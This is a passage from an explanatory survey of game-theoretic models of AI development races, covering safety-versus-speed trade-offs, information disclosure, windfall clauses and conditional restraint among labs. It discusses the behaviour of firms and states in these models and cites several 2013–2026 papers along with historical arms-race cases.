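The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates. The common rule almost stops capability research. If the rule may delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the lowest possible probability of catastrophe is 47 percent, with a research share of 7.7 percent and a takeoff period of 30 months. Most of the fall in that probability from 75 to 6 percent therefore requires a delay of years.

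As in the contest game, the labs' joint optimum is extreme partly because they lose so little by going slowly. Slower capability progress reduces the total at stake only through a discount of about 3 percent a year, and Gan leaves out the revenue that labs earn along the way. He also leaves out consumers and any victims who don't own a lab, so even the common rule is best only for the labs.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

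Racing adds 69 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe in Gan's calibration. Removing the contest while leaving the hazard externality in place eliminates 91 percent of that increase. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, removing the contest eliminates only 39 percent of the increase. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

In the contest game, how much of the gap in alignment work the contest explains depends on whether we remove the contest or free riding first. With four labs and r = 1, the alignment share is 25 percent. Setting r to 0 removes the contest and raises the share to 100 percent, because capability no longer earns a lab anything. Measured this way, the contest explains the whole 75-point gap. If we instead remove free riding first, by making each lab's survival depend only on its own alignment work, the share rises to 57 percent even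 though the contest continues. Removing the contest then closes the remaining 43 points, so it explains a little over half the gap. The two forces make each other worse, because a lab that ignores more of the danger it creates can be tempted away from alignment work by a smaller prize.

Gan's split also depends on how dangerous he assumes AI to be. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when he removes it first, 20 percent when he removes it second, and 44 percent on average, which makes the hazard externality slightly more important. The claim that the contest explains over ninety percent of the gap is therefore true for one order of removal at one assumed level of danger.

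### Open source and one lab's restraint

A common rule needs an enforcer. Gan finds that open source could achieve the same pace without one, if every lab published its capability findings immediately. All the labs would then work from the same frontier, so none could compete for the lead. Each lab's research would also move every lab forward by the same amount, bringing profits closer and adding to the danger in the same proportion. A lab deciding whether to speed up would therefore face the same trade-off as the whole industry, which removes the hazard externality.

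In Gan's model, publishing capability findings reduces labs' reason to speed up because it removes the publishing lab's lead, although losing a lead is usually a reason not to publish. Real releases fall well short of this ideal. A delay before publication gives the publishing lab a head start, and research that it keeps private gives it a reason to speed up again. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings. The result doesn't apply to publishing how much computing power goes to safety, because that wouldn't give rivals any capability findings.

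Restraint by a single lab achieves much less than the common rule. If one of the three labs cuts its research share from 50 percent to the 0.06 percent that the rule would set, the other two cut theirs only to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction that the rule would bring. Milder restraint by one lab achieves only a slightly larger fraction of what an equally strict common rule would. If one lab cuts its share to 10 percent, the reduction is 30 percent of what a 10 percent limit on all three would bring.

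If one lab slows down, its rivals may not. With three labs, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow slightly if the prize for leading is worth more than three times the business each lab keeps whether or not it leads, and speed up slightly if the prize is worth less. In Gan's baseline the prize is worth exactly three times that business, so the others don't react to a small slowdown. A promise by all three to follow the common pace wouldn't hold by itself, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

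### What Gan's inputs do to the result

Gan holds safety effort fixed, so no lab in his game can free ride by cutting its alignment budget. He explains that if labs could choose, they would move the computing power that serves customers into safety research, an odd result that arises because they earn nothing from serving customers in his payoff formula.

In the model, requiring every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, but the labs respond by increasing their research share from 50 to 75 percent, the most they can. With the same safety share under a common rule, the probability would be 4.1 percent. Labs also race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 audits safety but doesn't limit speed, so in the model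 the race continues.

Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent probability and the three companies from an example scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then chooses the value of κ that makes them do so. The 18 months is therefore an assumption rather than a prediction of the model. Gan uses the model to calculate how strong the contest would have to be to produce a race that fast, and what would happen without the contest.

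If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ makes labs choose a 50 percent share, because discounting and the hazard externality alone push their share above that. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. These don't refute his inputs, because the estimates weren't for a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous. But anyone who thinks the danger is that low even at full speed can't use this calibration to attribute the race to the prize. The model also can't fit a 50 percent share when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. If Gan keeps κ at its original value instead of refitting it, labs race even harder when the takeoff is shorter.

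### Why more firms can mean less safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work. Safety lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe ("doom") but delays AGI. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), calls this a static race because firms choose once and don't revise their choice as they learn how the others are doing.

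Their main result is that fragmentation, the division of the same total resources among more firms, shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous when it does. The same shift occurs in the contest game. With r = 1, two labs that divide a fixed pool of resources put half of it into alignment, while four labs put in only a quarter. With four labs, each controls less of the total safety effort and has more rivals to take the prize from.

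Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains why in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy. A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may sincerely want industry-wide rules, because binding their rivals too would reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. The model shows that such behaviour can be rational, but not whether a particular call for regulation is sincere or strategic.

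### When a third lab makes the race safer

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year earlier by one of the three, reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. It divides the prize by the same rule as the contest game, but the riskiest player alone determines the danger (the weakest-link rule). Players choose how tightly to restrict their technology, and looser restrictions make it both stronger and more dangerous. They therefore contribute to safety by choosing tighter restrictions, and the only disadvantage to them is a weaker position in the contest.

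All players then choose the same level of restraint, even if some care much more about winning than others, because a player that shows more restraint than the riskiest one gives up part of the prize without making anyone safer. The highest level they can all maintain depends only on the player most eager to win. No restraint is always an equilibrium too, and it is the only one if the contest is decisive enough.

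Suppose a catastrophe costs a player 1, losing costs nothing, and winning is worth v to the most eager player. If risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, then the probability of catastrophe p in the safest equilibrium satisfies

p/(1 − p) = rv(N − 1)/(N(N + v)),

provided the technology can be that dangerous. If winning is worth only a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost (v = 0.1), the formula gives the following probabilities.

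| Number of players | r = 3 | r = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 35% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

As in the other models, players are more reckless when the contest is more decisive. They become more careful as their number grows, so they are most reckless when there are only two. Each additional rival makes it less likely that a small step forward will win the prize, but a player who goes further than everyone else still faces all of the extra danger, however many others would die too.

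The table also contains an example of the racing at a loss that Dziuda describes. When two players both value winning at 0.1 and r = 30, each expects a payoff of about −0.39. A player that dropped out while the other carried on as before would expect −0.42, because it would face the same danger with no chance of winning. Each would expect nearly 0.05 if both kept to an almost safe level.

Polborn's result about the number of players assumes that no player values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe (v ≤ 1). In the contest game, a lab loses only its expected part of the prize in a disaster, and that part shrinks as labs join. Under the weakest-link rule with r = 1, the alignment share in the most careful equilibrium therefore falls from 67 percent with two labs to 57 percent with four, even though there is no free riding.

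In Gan's model, two labs each put 11 percent of their computing power into research and face a 53 percent probability of catastrophe. With three labs, the research share rises to 50 percent and the probability to 75 percent. With four or five, the share reaches its maximum of 95 percent and the probability is 81 percent. These figures assume that adding a lab reduces the danger each one poses, so that the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. The decisiveness of the contest, κ, matters about as much as the number of labs. With three labs, halving κ lowers the research share to 8 percent and the probability of catastrophe to 49 percent, while doubling it has the same effect as adding a fourth lab.

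Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when competing firms deploy a risky technology. The advantage of moving first can lead firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms can also learn from their rivals' experiments, so some may hold back too long to let others take the risk.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), competition among an AI provider's customers generally increases the provider's investment in safety. The customers are businesses that pay for access to a model and bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. This result is consistent with the race models, because these businesses aren't trying to build the dangerous technology before one another, but it means that "competition undermines safety" is too broad a claim.

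### Compute limits, mergers and a public project

Governments could try to slow a race by limiting each lab's computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in expectation, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether there are more or fewer firms than the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety. In that case, a limit on computing power would delay AGI but make it more dangerous. A regulator would need to know whether the industry was above or below the critical number. That depends on how likely doom is and how much firms value winning, and no one can measure either well.

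Dziuda suggests first limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can invest in both safety and new capability. The first step follows from the result about fragmentation. Polborn's earlier model is a reason for caution, since reducing four labs to two could make them more reckless if the most careless lab determines the danger. Having only one developer is safer in his model too, because that developer has no competitors.

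A public project that puts safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful, according to the article from the Harris School of Public Policy. The project would have to stay cautious while its rivals pulled ahead, because a government that started to care about winning would become another competitor.

The article also says that if one firm credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. This is more optimistic than Gan's model, in which rivals may speed up when a firm slows down slightly. In both models, the commitment must be credible, because a firm that can quietly return to full speed gives its rivals no reason to slow down.

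### Sharing the prize

Another approach is to leave the labs alone and make winning less valuable. In the contest game, suppose the labs agree to divide a fraction t of the prize equally and compete only for the rest. The alignment share becomes

1 − x = 1/(1 + (1 − t)r(N − 1)).

Sharing half of the prize has the same effect as halving r. With four labs and r = 1, sharing half raises the alignment share from 25 to 40 percent.

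*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies a proposal in which firms promise to donate a large part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. It adds this promise to the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which labs cut safety because they dislike losing to a rival. If labs would rather see the money go to a good cause than to a competitor, they mind losing less under the promise, and the winner chooses a safer system.

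Firms can gain from agreeing to the clause even though each would give away part of what it hopes to win, because a smaller prize that the winner is likely to survive to enjoy can be worth more than a larger one that probably ends in disaster. When no clear leader has emerged, some versions of the clause guarantee full safety and leave every firm better off. Firms benefit most when the race is most dangerous.

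The clause would take effect only once every competitor had signed. This would stop firms from leaving the promise to others, but it would also let any one of them block the clause by refusing to sign. Enforcing the clause would be even harder, because the winner of the race might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings meant to make it pay.

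## What changes when labs can see one another's capabilities

A game designer can announce every lab's capability or keep it secret. The best-known model of an AI race suggests that labs behave less sensibly when they know where they stand. A later model suggests that the effect of this knowledge depends on how much luck influences the result.

### A race between unequal labs

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race to build the first powerful AI. The race has four steps.

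1. Chance gives each of n labs a capability c. Every value between 0 and μ is equally likely.
2. Each lab chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Each lab's score is c − s, and the lab with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A lab's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whichever lab wins. The e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the lab doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

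Complete safety lowers a lab's score by one point, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. A lab can rarely overtake a stronger rival by skimping if μ is 10, but it nearly always can if μ is 0.5.

In this model, labs contribute by investing in alignment, and only the winner's investment counts. The losers get (1 − e)s on average, so when e is below 1 they also benefit from the winner's safety, which makes it a public good. At e = 1, the losers get nothing whatever the winner does, so there is no public good to free ride on and labs cut safety only to win.

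### Three levels of knowledge

Suppose that no lab knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this situation, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the labs are in the same position, so in a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one lab then cuts its safety by a small amount ε, there are two effects:

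- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the lab and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the lab gains εse/μ.
- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now less likely to work by ε. The lab loses ε/n.

The lab has no reason to change its safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if μ is at least en.

Now suppose that each lab knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. The equilibrium becomes

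s(x) = x/(e(n − 1) + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. Weak labs take the most risk. A weak lab seldom wins, so it seldom has to live with the results of cutting corners. The most capable lab always wins in this equilibrium, because stronger labs give up only part of their advantage for extra safety.

If all capabilities are public, what matters is the gap Δ between the two most capable labs. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win and get about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest level of safety that keeps the runner-up from overtaking:

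s = Δ/e,

or complete safety if Δ is at least e.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the probability of disaster. In the following table, k stands for e(n − 1) + 1.

| What labs know | Risk when μ is low | Risk when μ is high |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k), if μ < k | kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), if μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

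With two labs, e = 1 and μ = 2, making capabilities public raises the risk of disaster from 33 to 42 percent. If neither lab knows any capability, including its own, both choose safety s = 2/2 = 1 and the risk is zero. If each lab knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/2. The stronger lab's capability averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 33 percent. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals the gap between them, up to a maximum of 1. The gap is larger than 1 in a quarter of races, which are completely safe. In the other three quarters it averages 4/9, so the risk in those races is 5/9 and the overall risk is 3/4 × 5/9, or about 42 percent.

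### Why close rivals take risks

Individual races differ much more than the averages of 33 and 42 percent do. The next table applies the same formulas to three pairs of labs, still with e = 1 and μ = 2.

| Capabilities of the two labs | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.8 and 0.5 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 70% | 50% |

In the top row, both labs are strong. If their capabilities are private, each assumes it is probably well ahead and takes nearly every precaution. If both can see that only 0.1 separates them, the runner-up could win by cutting safety slightly. The leader then has to cut its own safety to stay in front, and the cuts continue until the leader's safety is down to 0.1. In the other two rows, making capabilities visible makes the race safer because the leader learns that it can be careful and still stay ahead.

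Public information can therefore also be safer on average than private information, if labs are mostly weak and don't much mind losing. With two labs, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is still zero if neither lab knows anything, but 56 percent if each knows only its own capability and 42 percent if all capabilities are public. With e still at 0.5, public information is more dangerous than private once μ exceeds about 1.67. At μ = 2, for example, the risk is 23 percent with public information and 19 percent with private.

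Armstrong and colleagues explain why private information eventually becomes safer than public information as μ rises. When capabilities are private, a disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which requires every lab to be weak. The probability of that falls quickly, in proportion to 1/μⁿ. When capabilities are public, a disaster is likely if the top two labs are close in capability, and the probability of that falls only in proportion to 1/μ.

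The number of labs also matters more when they can see one another. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two labs to five reduces the risk under private information from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because a weak lab is less likely to beat four others. Under public information, the same change increases the risk from 10 to 22 percent. The average gap between the top two of n labs is μ/(n + 1), so it halves when the number of labs goes from two to five.

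Based on these results, Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging labs to share capability information when μ and enmity are both low, and to keep it private when either is higher. They also noted that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach. When Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) published the model in *AI and Society*, they added that its lessons depended on whether the results held in more realistic models.

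### When luck can decide the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed one of the least realistic assumptions. In the original model, the lab with the highest score always wins, even if it leads by a hair. In theirs, a higher score only improves the odds. They write about two states that are racing to build a dangerous military technology, but the equations apply equally well to two labs. If the labs' scores are k₁ and k₂, lab 1 wins with probability

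1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The number m measures decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a lab a 62 percent chance of winning if m is 5, and 88 percent if m is 20. As m increases without limit, the leader's chance approaches certainty and the results approach those of the earlier model. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high when they are refining an existing technology.

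They find that when capabilities are revealed, labs that turn out to be far apart compete less, but labs that turn out to be close cut safety drastically. Solving their equations for two labs with enmity 1 shows how the balance between these effects depends on luck. The table gives the probability of disaster when both capabilities are public.

| Gap in capability | m = 2 | m = 5 | No luck (m unlimited) |
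|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 47% | 50% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% | 0% |

Two equally capable labs each choose a safety level of 2/(em), up to a maximum of 1, where a higher m means that luck matters less. If luck plays no part, they take no precautions, because the slightest cut in safety would win the race. With e = 1 and m = 5, a slight cut improves a lab's odds only modestly, so each keeps its safety at 40 percent. If m falls to 2, both labs choose maximum safety.

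At m = 5, a wide gap makes the race safer because the leader takes more care. The laggard takes less, so the statement that labs relax when they are far apart is true here only of the leader. The laggard's safety falls from 40 percent when the labs are level to 25 percent when it is a full point behind, and it still wins one race in five. At enmity 1, a lab that loses gets nothing, so it has little reason to be careful when it is unlikely to win.

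*Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that decide when to deploy a risky technology. If the rivalry is moderate or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't deploy the technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model a wider gap increases the risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low. Before publishing capabilities in the hope of calming a race, it would help to know how much the laggard minds losing.

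### Which effect is stronger?

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare public with private information for μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. Public information is more dangerous when m is above 6, and private information is when m is below 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a lab about a 65 percent chance of winning. When m is close to zero, both cases are safe because cutting corners hardly affects who wins.

The switch happens because lower decisiveness reduces risk most when the labs are level. For two labs with equal scores, a small gain in score raises the chance of winning at a rate of m/4, so halving m halves the incentive to cut safety. Close races are the main source of danger when capabilities are public. When capabilities are private, the winner is usually well ahead, and a small fall in m has little effect on either lab's odds. More luck also lets a weak lab that has taken few precautions win occasionally,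 which adds to the risk.

The figure of 6 isn't a general threshold. The example uses μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, where the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which leave out luck, give almost exactly the same risk for private and public information, about 49 percent. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, public information is safer even without luck.

The two models agree on other points. In both, risk increases with enmity and is lowest when labs don't know even their own capability. The latter result is hard to use because a lab can't easily avoid learning how good its own systems are. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this case as a lower bound on what states know.

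They also drop the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Let γ be the winner's share of the overall level of safety, and 1 − γ the loser's. At γ = 1 the winner's rule applies, and at γ = 0.5 both labs count equally, as under the sum rule. If neither lab knows any capability, the equilibrium level of safety is multiplied by

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e).

In the earlier example with e = 1 and μ = 2, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 halves each lab's safety and raises the risk of disaster from zero to 50 percent. Part of each lab's precautions now protects a rival's victory, which is worth nothing to the lab at that level of enmity. In simulations with public information, risk also rises as the loser's share grows. This matters for AI because a company that comes second will probably still have a powerful system.

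### Where the two papers part

The disagreement is mainly about how much luck affects the outcome. Strong rivals with high enmity are safer not knowing how close they are if the leader is certain to win, but safer knowing if the result is uncertain enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore favour openness in the early stages of research and privacy near the end of a race or in a well-established field. They also warn that exaggerated confidence about rapid progress can be dangerous, because states that believe a race is decisive have more reason to cut corners. They don't model the possibility that a lab might cut safety because it thinks its rival believes this, but they suggest it for later work.

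It isn't clear which case today's AI companies are in. Their products are refinements of similar methods, which suggests high decisiveness, but customers use several suppliers, so a small lead may win only a little extra business. The difference between the models is also narrower than their conclusions suggest, because in both, every lab learns either its rivals' exact capabilities or nothing about them. Labs can't bluff, spy, or choose which results to reveal, and they can't increase their underlying capability during the race.

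Both models also consist of a single decision. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that questions about observing rivals and coordinating over time don't arise in a static race such as the one in the 2016 paper. Labs that interact repeatedly could use public capability scores to check whether a rival is keeping to a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh find that a delay between internal progress and deployment makes such restraint harder to sustain. Secrecy that makes a single race safer could therefore remove the evidence labs need for an agreement.

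Making capabilities public can also make it easier to agree on a windfall clause. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that more versions of the clause are often acceptable to every firm once all capabilities are public, and that firms which signed earlier rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable the others are. The paper solves only the version of the race in which firms set their safety with full information. Even so, the result shows that publicity should be judged by the agreements it makes possible as well as by its direct effect on precautions.

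### Missiles, satellites and secret bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases, arranged by what the rivals knew and how far apart they were.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private capability | South Africa's nuclear weapons (low risk) | Long-range missiles in the 1950s (high risk) |
| Public capability | The space race (high risk) | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (low risk) |

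The space race fits the model best. Before October 1957, the United States underestimated Soviet progress on satellites, and President Eisenhower gave the American programme little priority. Sputnik showed publicly that the Soviet Union was ahead, but the rivals were close. In response, the United States sped up its programme, failed in a launch attempt that December, and put a satellite into orbit in January 1958.

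South Africa kept its nuclear programme secret, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Its rivals didn't respond by building weapons of their own. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers, including some with the technical ability to build a bomb, have chosen not to compete.

The missile race is harder to interpret. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the unverified boast gave the United States a reason to race, and that real evidence of a Soviet lead might have persuaded it not to. But American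 officials raced even though they believed they were far behind, which could just as well show that a powerful state won't accept second place when enmity is high.

The atomic bomb illustrates the effect of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it could have a bomb. It greatly increased its spending, and later went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The war also became much more urgent for the United States in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from greater certainty about the physics.

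The authors chose these cases to illustrate the model, and none of them measures how much safety a state gave up. They make it plausible that public capability can have either effect, but they can't show when one outweighs the other.

### A scoreboard is a treatment

Displaying labs' capability scores can change how much they invest in alignment, even when budgets, prizes and risks stay the same. A public score is therefore an experimental treatment, even if the designer only meant it to keep players informed. To measure its effect, a designer would have to run the game with and without public scores and change nothing else.

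The starting positions need as much care as the display. The models predict the least safety when the labs are level, everyone knows it, and luck plays little part. Designers usually give every lab the same budget because it seems fair, as with the four labs that start with 100 units each. Such a game may end in disaster because of the equal start, and its designer could mistake the result for a general finding about competition. Randomly assigning unequal capabilities would let designers compare close and distant rivals, with and without a scoreboard.

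Recording each lab's choices would also be better than counting disasters. In the example with μ = 2, publicity raises the average risk from 33 to 42 percent. A designer who only counted disasters would need roughly 500 games of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The predicted effect is much larger among close rivals and reversed among distant ones, so an overall average could hide both. People may also respond to a scoreboard for reasons that neither model includes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

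Designers should also decide exactly what the scoreboard shows. In both models, labs see one another's underlying capability before they choose how much safety to give up, but the scoreboard in a typical game shows the result after that choice. Unless luck also affects that result, the scoreboard reveals contributions as well as capability, and the designer can't tell which one the players are reacting to. But if the same luck helps decide who wins, it makes the race less decisive. A designer can avoid this by adding random error only to the displayed scores and using the true ones to determine the winner.

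## When repeated play lets labs hold back

In a game that labs play only once, none can respond to a rival that skimps on alignment. Real companies release one model after another, so each can adopt a strategy that game theorists call conditional cooperation, contributing to alignment as long as the others do. This works only if the labs care enough about later rounds and can respond to a rival that stops contributing before the race is over.

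### The threat to stop contributing

Suppose the four labs play the public-goods game from the first section repeatedly, and each sees what the others contributed in the previous round. Every lab follows the rule of contributing everything until any lab contributes less, then contributing nothing in all later rounds. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger.

Let δ be the weight a lab puts on the next round relative to the current one. A lab that keeps contributing gets 1.6 in every round, which is worth 1.6 + 1.6δ + 1.6δ² + … = 1.6/(1 − δ). A lab that free rides gets 2.2 once and 1 in every later round. Contributing is at least as good if

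1.6/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.2 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 1.6 ≥ 2.2 − 1.2δ, so the condition is

δ ≥ 0.5.

The threat is credible, because once the other three labs have stopped contributing, a lab does best to stop too. But it doesn't guarantee cooperation, because it is also an equilibrium for all four labs to contribute nothing from the start, whatever the value of δ.

The weight δ depends on the labs' patience and on the chance of another round. Suppose a lab values next year's payoff at 95 percent of this year's, and there is a 40 percent chance that somebody wins the race before then. Then δ is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, and the threat still works. If the chance of a win rises to 50 percent, δ falls to 0.475 and the threat fails. Cooperation can therefore break down as the race nears its end, even if the labs remain equally patient.

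A race also makes free riding more tempting. In the version of the game where a lab that keeps its unit takes 0.1 from each rival, a lone free rider gets 2.5 instead of 2.2, so δ has to be at least 0.6. If the labs know which round will be the last, the threat fails. Nobody has a reason to contribute in that round, because there is no later round in which to punish free riding. Since labs will free ride in the last round whatever happens, the threat of punishment then can't deter free riding in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

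### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh study conditional restraint in a race without rounds. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing), and a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate g between zero and one. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm's capability is above the threshold, and it would end all profits for both firms. The hazard may grow with the distance between the leading firm and the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

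Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival at A₂ earns profit at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂), with α > β > 0.

A firm's own progress raises its profit, and its rival's progress lowers it by a smaller proportion. If both advance together, both earn more.

In this model, the firms contribute to safety only by holding back, not by spending money on it, and holding back costs them profit growth. The shared good is time without danger. Restraint follows the weakest-link rule, since one firm above the threshold puts both in danger.

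### Only racing, both, or only pacing

Suppose both firms start level with the threshold. They can race forever, or they can pace, which here means advancing at exactly the speed of the threshold. Let r be the rate at which they discount later profits, and let the hazard above the threshold be a constant λ. As a multiple of a firm's current profit rate, the two paths are worth

pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

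racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth more than racing if λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth that the firms get from racing together. Fudenberg and Koh find that this is also the lower limit on λ for pacing to be an equilibrium.

The limit for racing is higher. If its rival races no matter what, a firm that slows down gives up its own growth, (1 − g)α, and the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

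The following table uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, values from one of the paper's illustrations. With these values, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Both |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing only |

In the middle row, both firms would rather pace, but they may still end up racing. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm with a small lead whose rival always races. The leader gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races from the start, and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing. The leader would gain from slowing down only if the rival also slowed down after catching up.

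When the hazard grows with distance, the same limits apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. Higher danger and faster safety progress both favour pacing. With g = 0.9 instead of 0.5, the limits in the example fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, but this effect is smaller than the reduction in what a firm gains by going faster than the threshold. But if the hazard rises gradually from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

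Whether firms hold back also depends on where they start. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races to close the gap, and a leader slightly above the threshold waits for both its rival and the threshold to catch up. If capability is already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing, because waiting would mean a long period of lost growth with the danger still present. So firms that would have kept to a safe pace from the start may be unwilling to return to one once they are far above the threshold.

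These equilibria don't need a grim trigger, the threat to race forever after any departure, because each firm responds only to the current position. Adding one doesn't widen the range in which permanent pacing is possible, provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Pacing must still be worth at least as much as racing. With a constant hazard, this condition doesn't depend on how patient the firms are. The four-lab game does require patience (δ ≥ 0.5), because a free rider there collects 2.2 for a whole round before anyone reacts. Here the rival immediately sees and matches any change of speed, so a firm gains nothing by free riding.

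Threats based on past behaviour can also sustain other arrangements. In some cases, both firms do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing, so cooperation between firms isn't always the safest course. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as losses in a disaster, and they note that firms that cared about the harm to everyone else would find it easier to hold back.

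### A delay before rivals can see

AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag L. A new level of capability becomes visible, earns profits and creates danger only after L, so a firm can race for that long before its rival notices. By then it is (1 − g)L further ahead than it should be, and the rival can't close the gap because both will be at full speed from then on.

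With a constant hazard, their formula for the value of breaking away in secret becomes, in the example above,

1/(1.5 + λ) − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)].

Pacing survives if this is no more than 0.40. The longest lag that allows pacing is about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9 and 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. One unit of time is how long a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. If the hazard is below 0.5, no lag is short enough, and if it is 1 or more, any lag allows pacing, because a firm would then hold back even if its rival never noticed a breach.

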